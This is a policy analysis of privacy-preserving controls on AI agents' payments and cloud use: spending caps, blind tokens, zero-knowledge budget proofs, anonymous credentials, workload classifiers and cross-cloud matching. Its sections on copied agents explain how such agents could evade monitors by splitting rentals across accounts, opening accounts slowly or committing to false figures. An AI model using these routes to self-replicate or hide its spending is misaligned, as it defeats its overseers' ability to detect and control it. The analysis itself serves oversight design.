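Limits can reduce spending, but some tests show little about whether they block the right purchases. *APEX* (2026) tested rules for agents that pay for online services and found that the rules cut total spending by 27.3 per cent, or $150, while only 52.8 per cent of requests succeeded. The paper attributes this success rate to deliberate blocking of requests that would have exceeded the budget, but a user may have wanted some of those purchases.

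Agents can't be trusted to keep to a budget themselves. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five leading agents could predict the cost of finishing a task. Stronger agents weren't necessarily better at it. The correlation between general ability and budget awareness was about 0.35, where 1 would be a perfect match. A generous budget may also encourage waste. In *EcoAgent-Bench* (2026), all three models tested spent more as their budgets grew, even on 72 tasks they could solve cheaply.

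Enforcing a cap outside the agent is also harder than it sounds. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 reports of agents overrunning their budgets, the costliest involving about $2,150. The collection doesn't show how common overruns are, because Khan looked for projects with such problems. Many existing tools check the total only after the agent has committed to a charge. Agents that share a budget can also overspend when several draw on the same remaining money at once. When Khan reproduced this error, the agents exceeded the cap in all 30 trials. They never exceeded it when a properly locked counter let only one agent draw on the budget at a time.

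Khan's own tool reserves money before each request, but by default it reserves four to six times the actual cost. If each request costs $10 and the tool reserves $50 for it, an agent with a $200 cap has to stop after spending $160. More accurate estimates take longer, and they don't solve the problem for models that reason at length before answering, because the model company bills for hidden reasoning whose length the user can't know in advance.

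Evidence on mandates comes from test systems. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, identified 48 threats to the current version of AP2 and rated eight as high in at least one type of deployment. They built their own deployment because no complete public one was available. They concluded that a purchase with a valid signature may not reflect the user's wishes if someone has manipulated the information behind it. A mandate that named a price and a seller would still limit how much money the user could lose.

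### What a limit on one account leaves out

The limits would have prevented the most expensive payment mistakes described earlier. A $50 payment cap would have stopped Lobstar Wilde from sending $450,000 in tokens, if the wallet could calculate the tokens' value in dollars. It would also have stopped the $100,000 transfer that an attacker obtained from AIxbt.

A spending cap would not have affected the mining on Alibaba's servers or the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents in those cases didn't buy anything. A cap also doesn't stop an agent from deleting a database. Preventing that requires restrictions on which systems the agent can enter and what it can do there.

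A limit also applies to only one account, while an agent or its copies may have several. Ten copies with separate $200 wallets could spend $2,000 in total, and cloud quotas have the same weakness. *Your Agent Says Yes* (2026), a study of agents in a simulated market, notes that its wallet check can block one agent's request without restricting what another agent asks for later. Khan points out that one provider's cap can't cover spending with other providers. A combined limit would require someone to link the accounts, the kind of monitoring limits were meant to avoid.

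Spending caps don't restrict income. If an agent were paid $500 a month into a wallet outside the user's control, a $200 cap on its original wallet would not apply to that money. Similarly, an agent using stolen credentials would be subject to the limits their owner chose, which may be much higher than its own.

Limits set by users don't protect against users who want their agents to gather resources, because those users can raise the cap or approve every request. Only a limit set by the provider could stop them, and the provider would need a reason to keep it in place for a customer willing to pay more.

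### Which monitoring is still needed

A low spending cap removes most of the financial reason to scan an agent's individual purchases for overspending. Spending about $20,000 on reviews to find one real case, as in the earlier example, makes little sense when the agent can lose at most $200. The wallet company needs only the amounts and a running total, so nobody has to search the model company's log of requests and emails to check for overspending.

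A spending limit caps the user's losses, but an agent can still harm other people without exceeding it. Ten hours on a server might cost $200 and still be enough to attack a hospital. Banks would have to keep looking for stolen cards and money laundering, since thieves and launderers can stay within a limit. Users and investigators would still need records of what an agent did to settle disputes and trace the cause of an incident.

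Quotas could, however, let cloud companies monitor fewer customers. If a company limited every new account to one server, it could concentrate its checks on customers who asked for more, instead of examining everyone's rentals. It would still have to look for agents that split their rentals across accounts, since those agents would never need to ask for a higher quota.

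## Proving that an agent's payments follow the rules without revealing them

With a zero-knowledge proof, an agent could prove to a company that a payment is within the user's limit without revealing anything else. Related methods let an agent show that it has permission to buy without naming its user, or keep sellers from linking two purchases to the same buyer (unlinkability). If these methods worked well enough, providers could enforce rules on agents without building the records that privacy advocates fear.

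### Signing a token without seeing it

David Chaum devised the blind signature in the early 1980s so that a bank could issue digital money without learning where its customers spent it. *Protocol-Embedded Compliance for Privacy-Preserving, Non-Custodial Digital Payments* (De Simone, Goodell and Samakovitis, 2026) still builds on it. Suppose the crop-insurance firm's bank sells one-dollar tokens to the firm's agent. The bank has a public key, which consists of a large number n and an exponent e, and a private exponent d that reverses e. All the arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by n.

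1. The agent picks a random serial number m and turns it into a number H(m) with a hash function, a public formula that nobody can run backwards.
2. It picks another random number r and sends the bank H(m)·rᵉ, which hides H(m).
3. The bank takes a dollar from the insurer's account, raises the number it received to the power d and returns the result, H(m)ᵈ·r.
4. The agent divides out r and keeps H(m)ᵈ, which is the bank's signature on m.
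5. The seller raises the signature to the power e, checks that the result is H(m), and asks the bank whether anyone has already spent m.

A small example shows why this works, though real systems need far larger numbers to be secure. Let n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, and suppose H(m) is 5 and r is 2. The agent computes 5 × 2³ = 40 and sends the bank 7, the remainder after dividing by 33. The bank computes 7⁷, which leaves a remainder of 28, and returns 28. The agent divides this by r to get 14. The seller checks that 14³ leaves a remainder of 5, which matches H(m). The bank signed 7 and later sees 5 and 14, but it can't link them because a different token with a different r could also have reached it as 7.

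The bank still knows how much the insurer withdrew, and the seller still knows what it sold, but they can't use the token to connect the two, even if they compare records. The method also takes fairly little computation. In tests for Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025), signing a token took the issuer 2.69 milliseconds and checking it took 0.037 milliseconds. But each token required exchanging 512 bytes, so a $180 concert purchase in one-dollar tokens would need 180 signatures and about 92 kilobytes of data.

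### Adding up hidden payments

A token shows only that a bank approved it. To check a budget, someone has to add up the payments, and Pedersen commitments make this possible while the amounts stay hidden. The agent commits to an amount v by publishing

C = gᵛ·hʳ

where r is random and g and h are public numbers whose relationship nobody knows. Since r could be anything, C reveals nothing about v. The agent can't later claim that C contains a different amount, because that would require knowing how g and h are related.

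Multiplying commitments adds the amounts inside them. Suppose the insurer's agent has a cap of $100 and makes payments of $20, $35 and $15. If R is the sum of the three random numbers, then

C₁ × C₂ × C₃ = g²⁰⁺³⁵⁺¹⁵·hᴿ = g⁷⁰·hᴿ

An auditor who sees only the three commitments can divide g¹⁰⁰ by their product. The result is g³⁰·h⁻ᴿ, a commitment to the unspent $30, although the auditor knows neither that amount nor the $70 spent. The agent then has to prove that the hidden remainder isn't negative.

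The proof is necessary because the exponents wrap round like the hours on a clock. If the agent had spent $110, the remainder of −10 would look the same as an enormous positive number. The agent writes the remainder in binary (0011110 for 30), commits to each digit, and proves that every digit is 0 or 1 and that together they make up the committed value. Seven binary digits can't represent a number above 127, so an agent that had overspent couldn't complete this "range proof". Each payment needs a range proof too, or the agent could invent a payment of −$50 to free up budget for another purchase.

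Proving digits one by one is slow, needing about 0.75 seconds and 28 kilobytes for a 32-digit binary number in Gopalakrishna's *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (2026). A newer method, Bulletproofs, took 6.2 milliseconds to make the proof and 1.0 millisecond to check it, and the proof was 608 bytes. A Bulletproofs proof for n digits is 32 × (9 + 2 log₂ n) bytes, so doubling the number of digits adds 64 bytes.

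The calculation covers only the payments the agent submits. If the agent left out the $35 payment, the remainder would seem to be $65 and the proof would still succeed. Someone who handles the money has to confirm that the list is complete.

### Cash that exposes overspenders

*Compact E-Cash* (Camenisch, Hohenberger and Lysyanskaya, 2006) removed the need for a separate signature for every coin. A user withdraws a whole wallet of coins at once and can still spend each one unlinkably. Each doubling of the wallet's size, such as from 512 coins to 1,024, adds only a little work to withdrawing and spending.

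*Balancing Accountability and Privacy Using E-Cash* (2006) adds a spending limit to anonymous e-cash, because governments want reports of large payments that it would otherwise hide. A user stays anonymous unless she spends a coin twice or exceeds a publicly known limit with any one merchant. The system can detect either violation and, if its designers choose, reveal her identity and other activity. Nobody holds a master key that could identify a user who followed both rules.

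*How to Win the Clone Wars* (Camenisch, Hohenberger and colleagues, 2006) describes a similar method that gives users new tokens each period, enough to log in anonymously up to n times. Slamanig applied the idea to cloud services. A customer buys a quota of processor time or storage and uses it anonymously until it runs out, so the cloud company can't learn the customer's habits. With such a quota, the insurer could hide the forty machines it rents on the night after a hailstorm among other customers' rentals.

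A short equation shows how a second use can expose a person whom the first use kept hidden. Crapis and Buterin, in *ZK API Usage Credits*, a proposal for paying privately for AI models and other online services, require each request to carry a value

y = k + a·x

Here k is the user's secret key, a is a number that depends on the key and the ticket the user is spending, and x is calculated from the request. Suppose k is 7 and a is 3. A request with x = 2 gives y = 13. Many lines pass through the point (2, 13), so it doesn't reveal the key. If the user spends the same ticket on another request with x = 5, then y = 22. The two points fix the line, so anyone who has both can work out that its slope is 3 and the key is 7. Under the proposal, whoever finds the key can claim the user's deposit.

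A software error could trigger this penalty for an honest user. An agent can safely retry an identical request because x stays the same, but if it changed one word of the request and reused the ticket, it would reveal its user's key.

### Credentials for anonymous agents

Most of the systems for agents limit the number of requests, which is simpler than limiting spending. Cloudflare, which sells protection against bots, wants to stop one abusive user of an AI platform without blocking its other users. The platform's agents run the same software from a small set of network addresses, so websites struggle to tell them apart.

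An anonymous credential proves that its holder is entitled to something without revealing who the holder is. Researchers tested two kinds. With one, an Anonymous Rate-Limited Credential (ARC), the issuer signs once and the agent derives up to N single-use tokens from the signature. Issuing a credential for 1,000 uses took the issuer 1.3 milliseconds and required 672 bytes of messages, compared with about 2.7 seconds and 500 kilobytes for 1,000 blind signatures. Checking each use takes 0.74 milliseconds, which is slower than checking a blind signature. The agent can use its tokens at many sites at once, but the issuer can't revoke them.

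Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT) hold a hidden balance. At each use, the agent proves that it has enough credit, and the site returns a new credential with a smaller balance that the site can't read. A site can cut off an agent by withholding the new credential. The agent has to finish one request before starting the next, which would be awkward for an agent running many tasks at once.

Both kinds require the issuer and the site to share a secret key, so a credential issued by Cloudflare would work only at sites behind Cloudflare. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes letting independent "anchors" vet the operators of bots. An anchor might check that the operator is a registered company or charge it $100. The agent then proves to each new site that it holds some anchor's endorsement, and the site gives it a credential with a usage limit. The site can identify the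 anchor but not which of the anchor's customers is visiting.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, went further in June 2026 when it sketched Private Access Control Tokens (PACT). In PACT, an "anchor" vouches for the user. The anchor could be any service that has a relationship with the user, such as a paid subscription or an account in good standing. The site learns only that one of the anchors it trusts endorsed the user. An agent could carry its user's credential, in which case the agent's misbehaviour would reduce the user's own access. Alternatively, the agent's operator could act as the anchor.

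In *STAR*, Akama, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2026) replace most of the cryptography with an enclave, a walled-off part of a processor that the service's own staff can't read. The user sends the enclave an encrypted credential and a counter, which it turns into a one-time code. The service sees only whether the code has appeared before. One processor core handles about 13,900 requests a second. The researchers say STAR is 28.3 times faster than ARC and another scheme, but comparing its throughput with Cloudflare's own timing for ARC, measured on a different machine, suggests it is closer to ten times faster than ARC. Users must trust the hardware, and the analysis excludes physical attacks on it.

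| System | Who issues | Who checks | What stays hidden from the checker | Cost of each use | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | An issuer that shares a key with sites | The site | The user, and which visits are theirs | 288 bytes, 0.74 ms | Under discussion as a standard |
| ACT | The same | The site | The same, plus the balance | About 2,000 bytes, 1.8 ms | Demonstration |
| Anonymous Bot Authentication | An anchor, then the site | The site or its contractor | Which of the anchor's customers is visiting | No measurements; ACT's cost plus a slower proof on joining | Draft, July 2026 |
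| PACT | An anchor, then the site | The site or its contractor | The user and the anchor | No measurements | Sketch |
| STAR | The service's enclave | The service | Which registered user is visiting | 192 bytes, about 0.07 ms | Working prototype |

The times in the table are for the checker's computer. They are short enough for buying a concert ticket or a two-cent weather reading, so computing time is unlikely to decide whether anyone uses these systems.

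Credentials could also make it harder for an agent to spread its rentals across many accounts. In Rescorla and Barnes's design, an endorsement produces a code that depends on the site's domain name and the current time window, so a site gets the same code if the endorsement is reused within that window. A cloud company could therefore refuse a firm a second account without knowing which firm it was.

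The protection depends on how many endorsements an agent can collect. *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026), a draft from staff at Google, Mozilla and Cloudflare, states that a malicious user who can make X requests before a site cuts off a credential, and who holds E endorsements, can make X × E requests in total. With a quota of one server per endorsement, an agent with five endorsements could rent five servers.

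### Paying privately for services

Crapis and Buterin's proposal applies the same ideas to money. A user deposits a sum D once and then sends numbered requests. The number i starts at zero, and each request may cost up to C_max. The server refunds whatever a request doesn't use, and R is the total refunded so far. For each request the user proves, without revealing i or R, that

(i + 1) × C_max ≤ D + R

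With a $100 deposit and a maximum of $2 a request, the user can make 50 requests. If each costs 50 cents, the refunds come to $75, and the user can make up to 87 requests in all before collecting more refunds. The server can check that each request has been paid for, but not whether two requests came from the same depositor.

The proposal also includes a second deposit, which the server can destroy if the user breaks its rules, for example by asking for help with a weapon. The server can't keep that money, so it gains nothing by accusing honest users.

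One reply under *ZK API Usage Credits* pointed out that the initial deposit is a public blockchain transaction, so anyone who can identify the wallet through an exchange's records knows that its owner uses the service. Another reader doubted that a large AI company could accept anonymous payers under money-laundering law. A developer later built a demonstration of most of the design but left out the part that exposes a user who spends a ticket twice.

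Two other proposals rely on hardware enclaves. *A402* keeps payments in a vault inside an enclave, and *PrivateX402* replaces the x402 facilitator with an enclave. The designers of *PrivateX402* hope to replace the enclave later with zero-knowledge proofs. Neither enclaves nor zero-knowledge proofs help if the agent writes its user's name in the readable reason field that Stantchev warned about.

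### Compliance checks inside the payment

*Compliance-Aware Agentic Payments on Stablecoin Rails* (See and Tan, 2026) demonstrates a way to check an agent's stablecoin payment before it goes through. See and Tan work for Singapore's central bank and its media regulator but wrote in a personal capacity. A program on the blockchain checks each payment against rules on sanctions and the source of funds and records "pass", "fail" or "pending". In one scenario, a payment was too large to go through without evidence of where the money came from, so a compliance agent paid the permitted part at once and held the rest until the buyer supplied the evidence.

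The system automates compliance more than it protects privacy, because it records its results on the blockchain and links the evidence to the buyer's identity. The demonstration covers only two scenarios and includes no measurements of speed or errors.

De Simone and colleagues propose a design meant to keep the payer's identity out of the payment. Users hold digital cash on their own devices, and a recognised service signs a statement that each transfer meets the rules. The statement is attached to the money, and a transfer without one is invalid. Banks take part only when someone withdraws the money or cashes it in. They contrast this with GNU Taler, an existing Chaum-style system that hides the payer's identity but relies on one operator to issue the coins, settle the payments and apply the rules. Their design is only a proposal, and the services that sign the statements would need to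 know enough about each transfer to judge it.

### When the proof is valid but the number is false

Gopalakrishna's measurements come from a working gateway that checks proofs passed between agents. Agents now tend to send each other the raw data or simply claim that it complies. An outsider can manipulate an agent into making a false claim, but not into producing a valid proof of one. In the test case, one agent proved that a client's order was within a $10 million limit without revealing that it was for $7.35 million, and the other agent received only permission to proceed.

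The gateway rejected altered proofs, proofs reused for a different order, and rules that the firm's managers hadn't signed. Without the last check, an agent could write its own rule and might set the limit at $20 million. All 2,000 attempts to forge part of a proof failed, although the security depends on the mathematics and the attempts mainly tested the code.

The proof covers only the number the agent committed to, which may not be the true one. Suppose the insurer's agent has spent $240 against a $200 limit. It can commit to $180 and correctly prove that $180 is below the limit. Gopalakrishna regards this possible mismatch, more than the resources needed to make proofs, as the main limit on the approach.

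The best remedy is for whoever keeps the original record to make the proof or sign the commitment. For an agent's spending, that would usually be the wallet company or bank that handles the payments. It could send the cloud company a proof that the agent is within budget without sending the list of purchases. The wallet company would still see everything it sees today, so the proof would protect the insurer's privacy from other companies but not from the wallet company.

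Gopalakrishna also tried tying each proof to an attestation, a signed statement by hardware about which software it is running. The attestation contains a code calculated from the commitment, and the proof contains a code calculated from the attestation, so nobody can swap either for another. Gopalakrishna tested this with a simulated attestation authority, which showed that the procedure works but offers no security. Even real hardware would show only which program had read the number. The program would also need a secure connection to the original record, or someone could give it a false record.

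A proof about one wallet, like a spending limit on it, doesn't cover payments from another. Many instructions also can't be expressed as arithmetic. An agent can prove that it paid less than $200 for seats, but not that it chose the seats the user would have wanted. Proving that an AI model did its calculations correctly is possible in principle, but Gopalakrishna cites a proving time of about 15 minutes for a single response from a fairly small model.

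### Two agencies that each know half

Investigators sometimes need to find the person responsible for an agent. China has built a national system for this, which He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, describe. They call the method split-knowledge binding, because two government agencies each hold half of the link between an agent and its owner:

1. The owner proves who they are to the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. The ministry gives a reference number, but no name, to the State Information Center, a public institution affiliated with the government's economic planning agency.
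2. The center links that number to the agent's public key and issues a credential showing that the agent has a verified owner.
3. The agent shows proof of the credential to services that ask for it, and they keep a record of each call.

The services never receive the name or the reference number. The ministry knows the owner and the center knows the agent, but neither knows both, so a thief who stole only one agency's database couldn't name an agent's owner.

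A judicial or law-enforcement authority can uncover the link by compelling the center to hand over the reference number and then compelling the ministry to name the person. The separation depends on law and procedure, so no technical barrier stops an improper order. Both agencies belong to the same state, and He and colleagues acknowledge that a state able to compel both can identify anyone. Nobody notifies the person. Each agency can log its own step, but no oversight body can currently combine the two logs to see how often the authorities identify people.

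The centre can also link all of one person's agents under a single reference number and cut them off at the request of authorised government agencies. The paper doesn't establish which agencies qualify or how an owner could appeal. Criminals might pay someone else to register, and the authorities would then trace the agent to that person instead of the criminals. A victim of a fraudulent agent can learn who owns it only through the authorities.

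A cryptographic alternative would divide the power to unmask among several parties and require a set number of them to cooperate. He and colleagues concede that this would resist abuse better. They chose institutional separation because China's existing identity service already worked that way, and they note that a government would probably appoint the key holders anyway. They would judge any such system by whether courts really constrain the authorities, but they decline to say whether China's courts do.

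These accounts of the system come from its builders. Registration is voluntary under current law, but agents will need it to use services that require it. The builders published before their public launch, planned for the third quarter of 2026, so they report no figures on use, errors or requests to identify owners.

### Sanctions, split purchases and timing

Privacy is harder to preserve when the rule concerns who is paying. A sanctions check compares names with a list, so somebody has to know the names. A bank could screen the insurer before issuing tokens, and each token would then show that its holder had passed. In Privacy Pools, a blockchain system that De Simone and colleagues discuss, users prove that they belong to a group that meets the rules without revealing which member they are. But governments keep adding names to sanctions lists, and an ARC credential would still work after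 its holder was added. Issuers would have to make credentials expire quickly and screen customers again before issuing new ones.

A proof may also fail to satisfy the law. Under international standards, payment companies should pass on information about the payer and the recipient, and a proof that neither is on a list doesn't contain their names. Regulators would have to accept the proof as a substitute or require some company to keep a record of the names.

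Unlinkability also hides patterns that monitoring is meant to find. A cloud company might recognise a second account from the same firm, but another cloud company would see a different code for the same endorsement. An agent could rent one server from each of ten companies, and none of them could tell that it had rented from the others. Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge that their scheme makes patterns of misuse harder to detect and doesn't support auditing a bot's behaviour or blocking a particular bot.

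Timing can still reveal who is spending. If the insurer withdraws 180 tokens at nine o'clock and someone spends 180 tokens a minute later, the bank can guess who spent them. Schlesinger and colleagues warn that a site could recognise a new credential by how soon the agent uses it, and could even delay issuing one to make the agent stand out. A former Hugging Face engineer, replying to Crapis and Buterin, noted that an AI company also sees the length of each answer and how quickly it starts, which software could use to group requests. The engineer suggested selling answers in a few fixed sizes so that many requests would look alike, at an extra cost of roughly 20 to 40 per cent.

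Anonymity also requires other customers with similar activity. If only one customer rents forty machines on the night after a hailstorm, hiding the account holder's name does little to conceal their identity.

### Who controls the credentials, and what exists now

Whoever issues credentials could decide which agents may trade. Mozilla raises this objection to Apple's Private Access Tokens, in use since 2022, because they depend on a device's manufacturer to vouch for the device. In 2023, Google abandoned a more intrusive plan that would have let websites accept only approved browsers. Mozilla competes with both companies, but the concern also applies to its own design, in which "anchors" vouch for visitors. Sites that can't see which anchor vouched for a visitor may trust only a few well-known anchors, and a small firm's agent might then have to use one of those or go without. Mozilla proposes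 calculating a combined abuse score for each anchor, so that sites could judge new anchors without identifying their customers.

Governments could issue credentials instead. EU law requires every member state to offer its residents a digital identity wallet. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) proposes that a single registered issuer check each person's wallet and give them a limited number of blind tokens, which they could let an agent spend. Sites that receive the tokens would learn nothing about the person. But the limit works only if the wallet allows each person just one pseudonym at the issuer, and people could still rent out their tokens.

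Blind tokens are already in everyday use for simpler purposes. Apple uses them to check that people are entitled to its private browsing and AI services without linking their activity to their identity, and the search company Kagi uses them for private searches. In these cases, a few companies agreed in advance whose tokens to accept. An agent shopping across the web would need thousands of unrelated sellers to agree, and the drafts for such an arrangement date only from mid-2026. The methods for checking a hidden budget or an agent's compliance have reached only the prototype and demonstration stage, and no large payment company is known to use them for agents' purchases.

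## Checking cloud use without reading customers' work

A proof that a payment is within budget doesn't show what the rented server does. A cloud company could find out by opening the customer's files, but it would then see trade secrets and personal data. Cloud companies generally promise not to look without permission unless the law compels them or a fault requires it. They can still learn something about what a server does by observing it from outside.

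### What the bill reveals

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) points out that customers can fake a name or an address but can hardly alter the record of how many processors they rented and for how long. Multiplying the processors' combined top speed by the hours rented gives an upper limit on the computation a customer could have done. A customer would need about 60,000 Nvidia H100 processors for 90 days to train a model large enough to report under Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI. Few customers rent that many, so those who do are easy to find.

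Cloud companies also measure network traffic. An agent that copies a large model to a new server has to transfer the model's weights, often more than 100 gigabytes. But honest customers do the same when they download a model from a public library. Once the model is running, it may send little data. At 50 tokens (word fragments of about four characters) a second, its output would total about 17 megabytes a day.

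How quickly accounts are opened can reveal that one customer has split a rental among them. Forty accounts opened within ten minutes from one network address probably have the same owner, although they might belong to a class of students starting a course. An agent could avoid this check by opening one account a day. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) advises overseers to assume that jobs from separate customers may all belong to one actor.

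### Telling training from other work

Workload classification means guessing from such signals whether a job is training a model, running one (inference) or doing something else. Training leaves a distinctive physical trace because, after processing each batch of text, the computer works backwards to decide how to adjust the model's weights. This second step takes about twice as much calculation as the first, so training on a text uses roughly three times as much energy as running the model on it.

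Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia processors already provide, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. Across about 1,400 runs, their classifier distinguished training from other jobs with 98.2 per cent accuracy and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of the other jobs. It did worse against evaders who had studied an earlier version, catching between 43 and 87 per cent of the training when they used a disguise new to the classifier.

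Whoever controls a machine's software could forge these readings. That includes a firm with its own servers, but usually not a cloud customer. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided the problem by clamping a probe around the power cable of one processor. They separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy from five-second recordings. The disguises they tested slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent, so hiding training would be expensive.

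Both studies trained a classifier to recognize forbidden work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded the work the operator had declared and flagged anything that looked different. The method caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if each of 10,000 processors produced one every 8.8 hours, a cloud company would get about 27,000 false alarms a day.

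The recordings of declared work are also a weak point. In one of Kimpson's tests, mixing 18 five-second samples of training into 340 genuine ones stopped the monitor from detecting one kind of hidden training.

*Governing Through the Cloud* warned that even a 5 per cent error rate might be too high for a company that had to report its suspicions to a regulator. If 100,000 customers were running models and a classifier wrongly flagged 3 per cent of them as training models, 3,000 customers would come under suspicion for something they had not done and that is usually lawful.

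### A copied agent looks like an ordinary customer

These results offer little help in finding an agent that has copied itself, because the copy would be running a model (inference), not training one. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier labels inference "not training", and Kimpson treats inference as permitted work. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) creates its innocent comparison case by replacing the main training run with inference. In focusing on training, the researchers were following the law and most policy proposals. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, found that the EU, US and UK computing thresholds all concern training and impose no duties on inference.

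A copied agent could also be very small. Many open models work well with each weight stored in about half a byte, and an Nvidia B200 processor has 183 gigabytes of usable memory. The table assumes some of that memory is left free for the agent's work and a B200 rents for $5 an hour, though prices vary between suppliers.

| Model size | Storage for the weights | B200s needed | Rent for a 720-hour month |
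|---|---|---|---|
| 120 billion weights | 60 GB | 1 | $3,600 |
| 229 billion | 115 GB | 1 | $3,600 |
| 397 billion | 199 GB | 2 | $7,200 |
| 1 trillion | 500 GB | 4 | $14,400 |

The first three sizes match open models that Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran on B200s in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They used four processors for the 229-billion-parameter model and eight for the 397-billion-parameter one. That many processors lets a company serve many users at once, but an agent working only for itself could manage with fewer.

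Four B200s do about as much computation as nine H100s. The smallest site that anyone has proposed regulating has the equivalent of 16 H100s, according to *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026). A site of that size draws about 20 times as much electricity as a typical household, so it would stand out on a residential meter, but inside a commercial data centre it would be one small customer's share of the load.

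Suppose 20,000 customers each run a model on one to four processors day and night, and one of them is a copied agent. A rule that flagged this pattern would be right about only one customer in 20,000. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) considers whether cloud companies could instead look for misuse that needs exceptionally heavy inference, such as searching software for security flaws, but concludes that such use may not stand out.

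Customers' declarations of what they plan to run could narrow the search. If the crop-insurance firm declared that its server would only model hail, running a language model there would contradict that declaration. Gargiulo and Kulp's results suggest that a probe could distinguish a hail model from a language model. But an agent opening its own account could truthfully declare that it was running a language model, which would not distinguish it from the thousands of start-ups that do the same.

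### Accounts that two clouds have both flagged

An agent that rents from two cloud companies may look only slightly suspicious to each. The companies could exchange lists of flagged accounts, but each would then learn about customers who had nothing to do with it. Private set intersection is a cryptographic method for finding the accounts on both lists without revealing the others. One common version works like this:

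1. The companies turn each flagged customer's identifier, such as a card number, into a number with the same public formula.
2. Cloud A raises each of its numbers to a secret power and sends the results to Cloud B. All the arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by an agreed prime number.
3. Cloud B raises these results to its own secret power and returns them in the same order.
4. Cloud B sends its own customers' numbers, already raised to its secret power, and Cloud A raises them to its power.
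5. Cloud A looks for results that appear in both sets.

A customer on both lists ends up with the same final number on each because the order in which the clouds apply their secret powers doesn't matter. In this example, the prime is 23, Cloud A's secret power is 3 and Cloud B's is 5. Real systems use far larger numbers.

| Flagged customer | Starting number | After its own cloud's power | After both powers |
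|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud A, first | 4 | 18 | 3 |
| Cloud A, second | 9 | 16 | **6** |
| Cloud A, third | 13 | 12 | 18 |
| Cloud B, first | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Cloud B, second | 9 | 8 | **6** |

Cloud A learns that its second customer is on both lists. It also receives a number for Cloud B's other customer, but it can't work out who that is without Cloud B's secret power.

Matching could remove many false alarms. In the earlier example of ten unauthorised agents among ten million, a single detector raised about 10,000 false alarms. If two clouds each ran such a detector on the same customers and made independent errors, only about ten honest customers would appear on both lists, along with nearly all the real cases. The errors may not be independent, though, because a hailstorm could make the insurer's rentals look odd to both clouds.

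The method finds nothing if the agent uses a different card and email address at each company. It also relies on companies listing only customers they have flagged. Cloud A could add a customer it had never flagged to learn whether Cloud B had flagged that customer.

### Patterns across many conversations

An agent may not need to rent a server. *Signals in the Noise* points out that it could buy access to a commercial model, which some companies sell to customers who use pseudonyms. The cloud company would then have no separate record of the agent, but the model company would have the agent's requests and bill.

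Model companies can study such requests without staff reading individual conversations. In December 2024, Anthropic described a system for this called Clio. An AI model summarises each conversation and leaves out personal details. Software groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title for each group. Staff see a group only if it includes enough different accounts.

Suppose the minimum is 50 accounts. Staff might learn that 3,000 accounts had asked for help comparing server prices, but not that the insurer was one of them. If 60 accounts sent nearly identical requests for help opening cloud accounts, the pattern might reveal a single operator. Ten copied agents with an account each would fall below the minimum or blend into a larger group. A lower minimum would make them easier to find but would also expose users with unusual illnesses or legal problems.

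Software still processes every conversation, so users have to trust the company to restrict access to the summaries. To suspend suspicious accounts, staff would also have to trace a group back to its members, who would then lose the privacy that grouping gave them.

### Auditing messages that the auditor can't read

Zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a payment follows a rule, can also prove facts about an agent's messages. In *Zero-Knowledge Audit for Internet of Agents*, Jing and Qi (2025) built an audit for agents that communicate through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to tools. The agent keeps its messages during a session, then counts the messages of each type. It sends an outside auditor the counts, a hash of each message (a short code calculated from the text) and a proof that the counts are correct.

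The auditor might learn that the insurer's agent made three tool requests and received three replies, but it would not learn whether a request was for one server or forty. The audit is therefore more useful for settling billing disputes than for finding unauthorised rentals.

Jing and Qi report that the audit added less than 4.14 per cent overhead to communication, partly because the agent makes the proof after the session ends. But their test sessions had only eight messages, and they set the system to handle at most 64 bytes per message, or about ten English words. Agents often exchange far longer messages, and the time needed to make a proof grew faster than the number of messages.

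The hashes might also reveal more than the researchers intended. Their formula adds no random number to the message, so an auditor could guess a short, predictable message, hash it and look for a match. An agent could also leave out a message before making the proof. An auditor could detect this by comparing hashes from both sides of the conversation, unless the two agents had agreed to hide the same message.

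Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* that full zero-knowledge auditing is most useful when an auditor asks for a particular check. For a constant stream of requests, checking a small sample takes much less computation but offers only statistical assurance. An auditor could therefore ask the insurer for a proof after an incident instead of after every session.

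### What an encrypted server can prove

Confidential computing protects a customer's work from the company that owns the computer. The processor encrypts the memory of the customer's virtual machine and keeps the key from the cloud company's software. It can also produce an attestation, which Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, explain for AMD's version:

1. As the virtual machine starts, a small security processor on the chip calculates a hash of the machine's initial software.
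2. The security processor signs a report containing the hash. The signing key depends on secrets that AMD fixed in the chip during manufacture.
3. An overseer checks the signature against AMD's certificates, which shows that the report came from a genuine AMD chip.
4. The overseer compares the hash with those of known programs.

AI jobs also need a graphics processor, which produces its own report. Nvidia's report contains 64 records that describe the processor's firmware and settings, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025).

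The report lets the overseer verify that the chip is genuine, that encryption is on and which software the machine started with. It doesn't show what the software did next or whether the user approved it. The measurement is "identity, not behavior", as Asad and colleagues put it, so a program with a hidden flaw would still produce a valid report.

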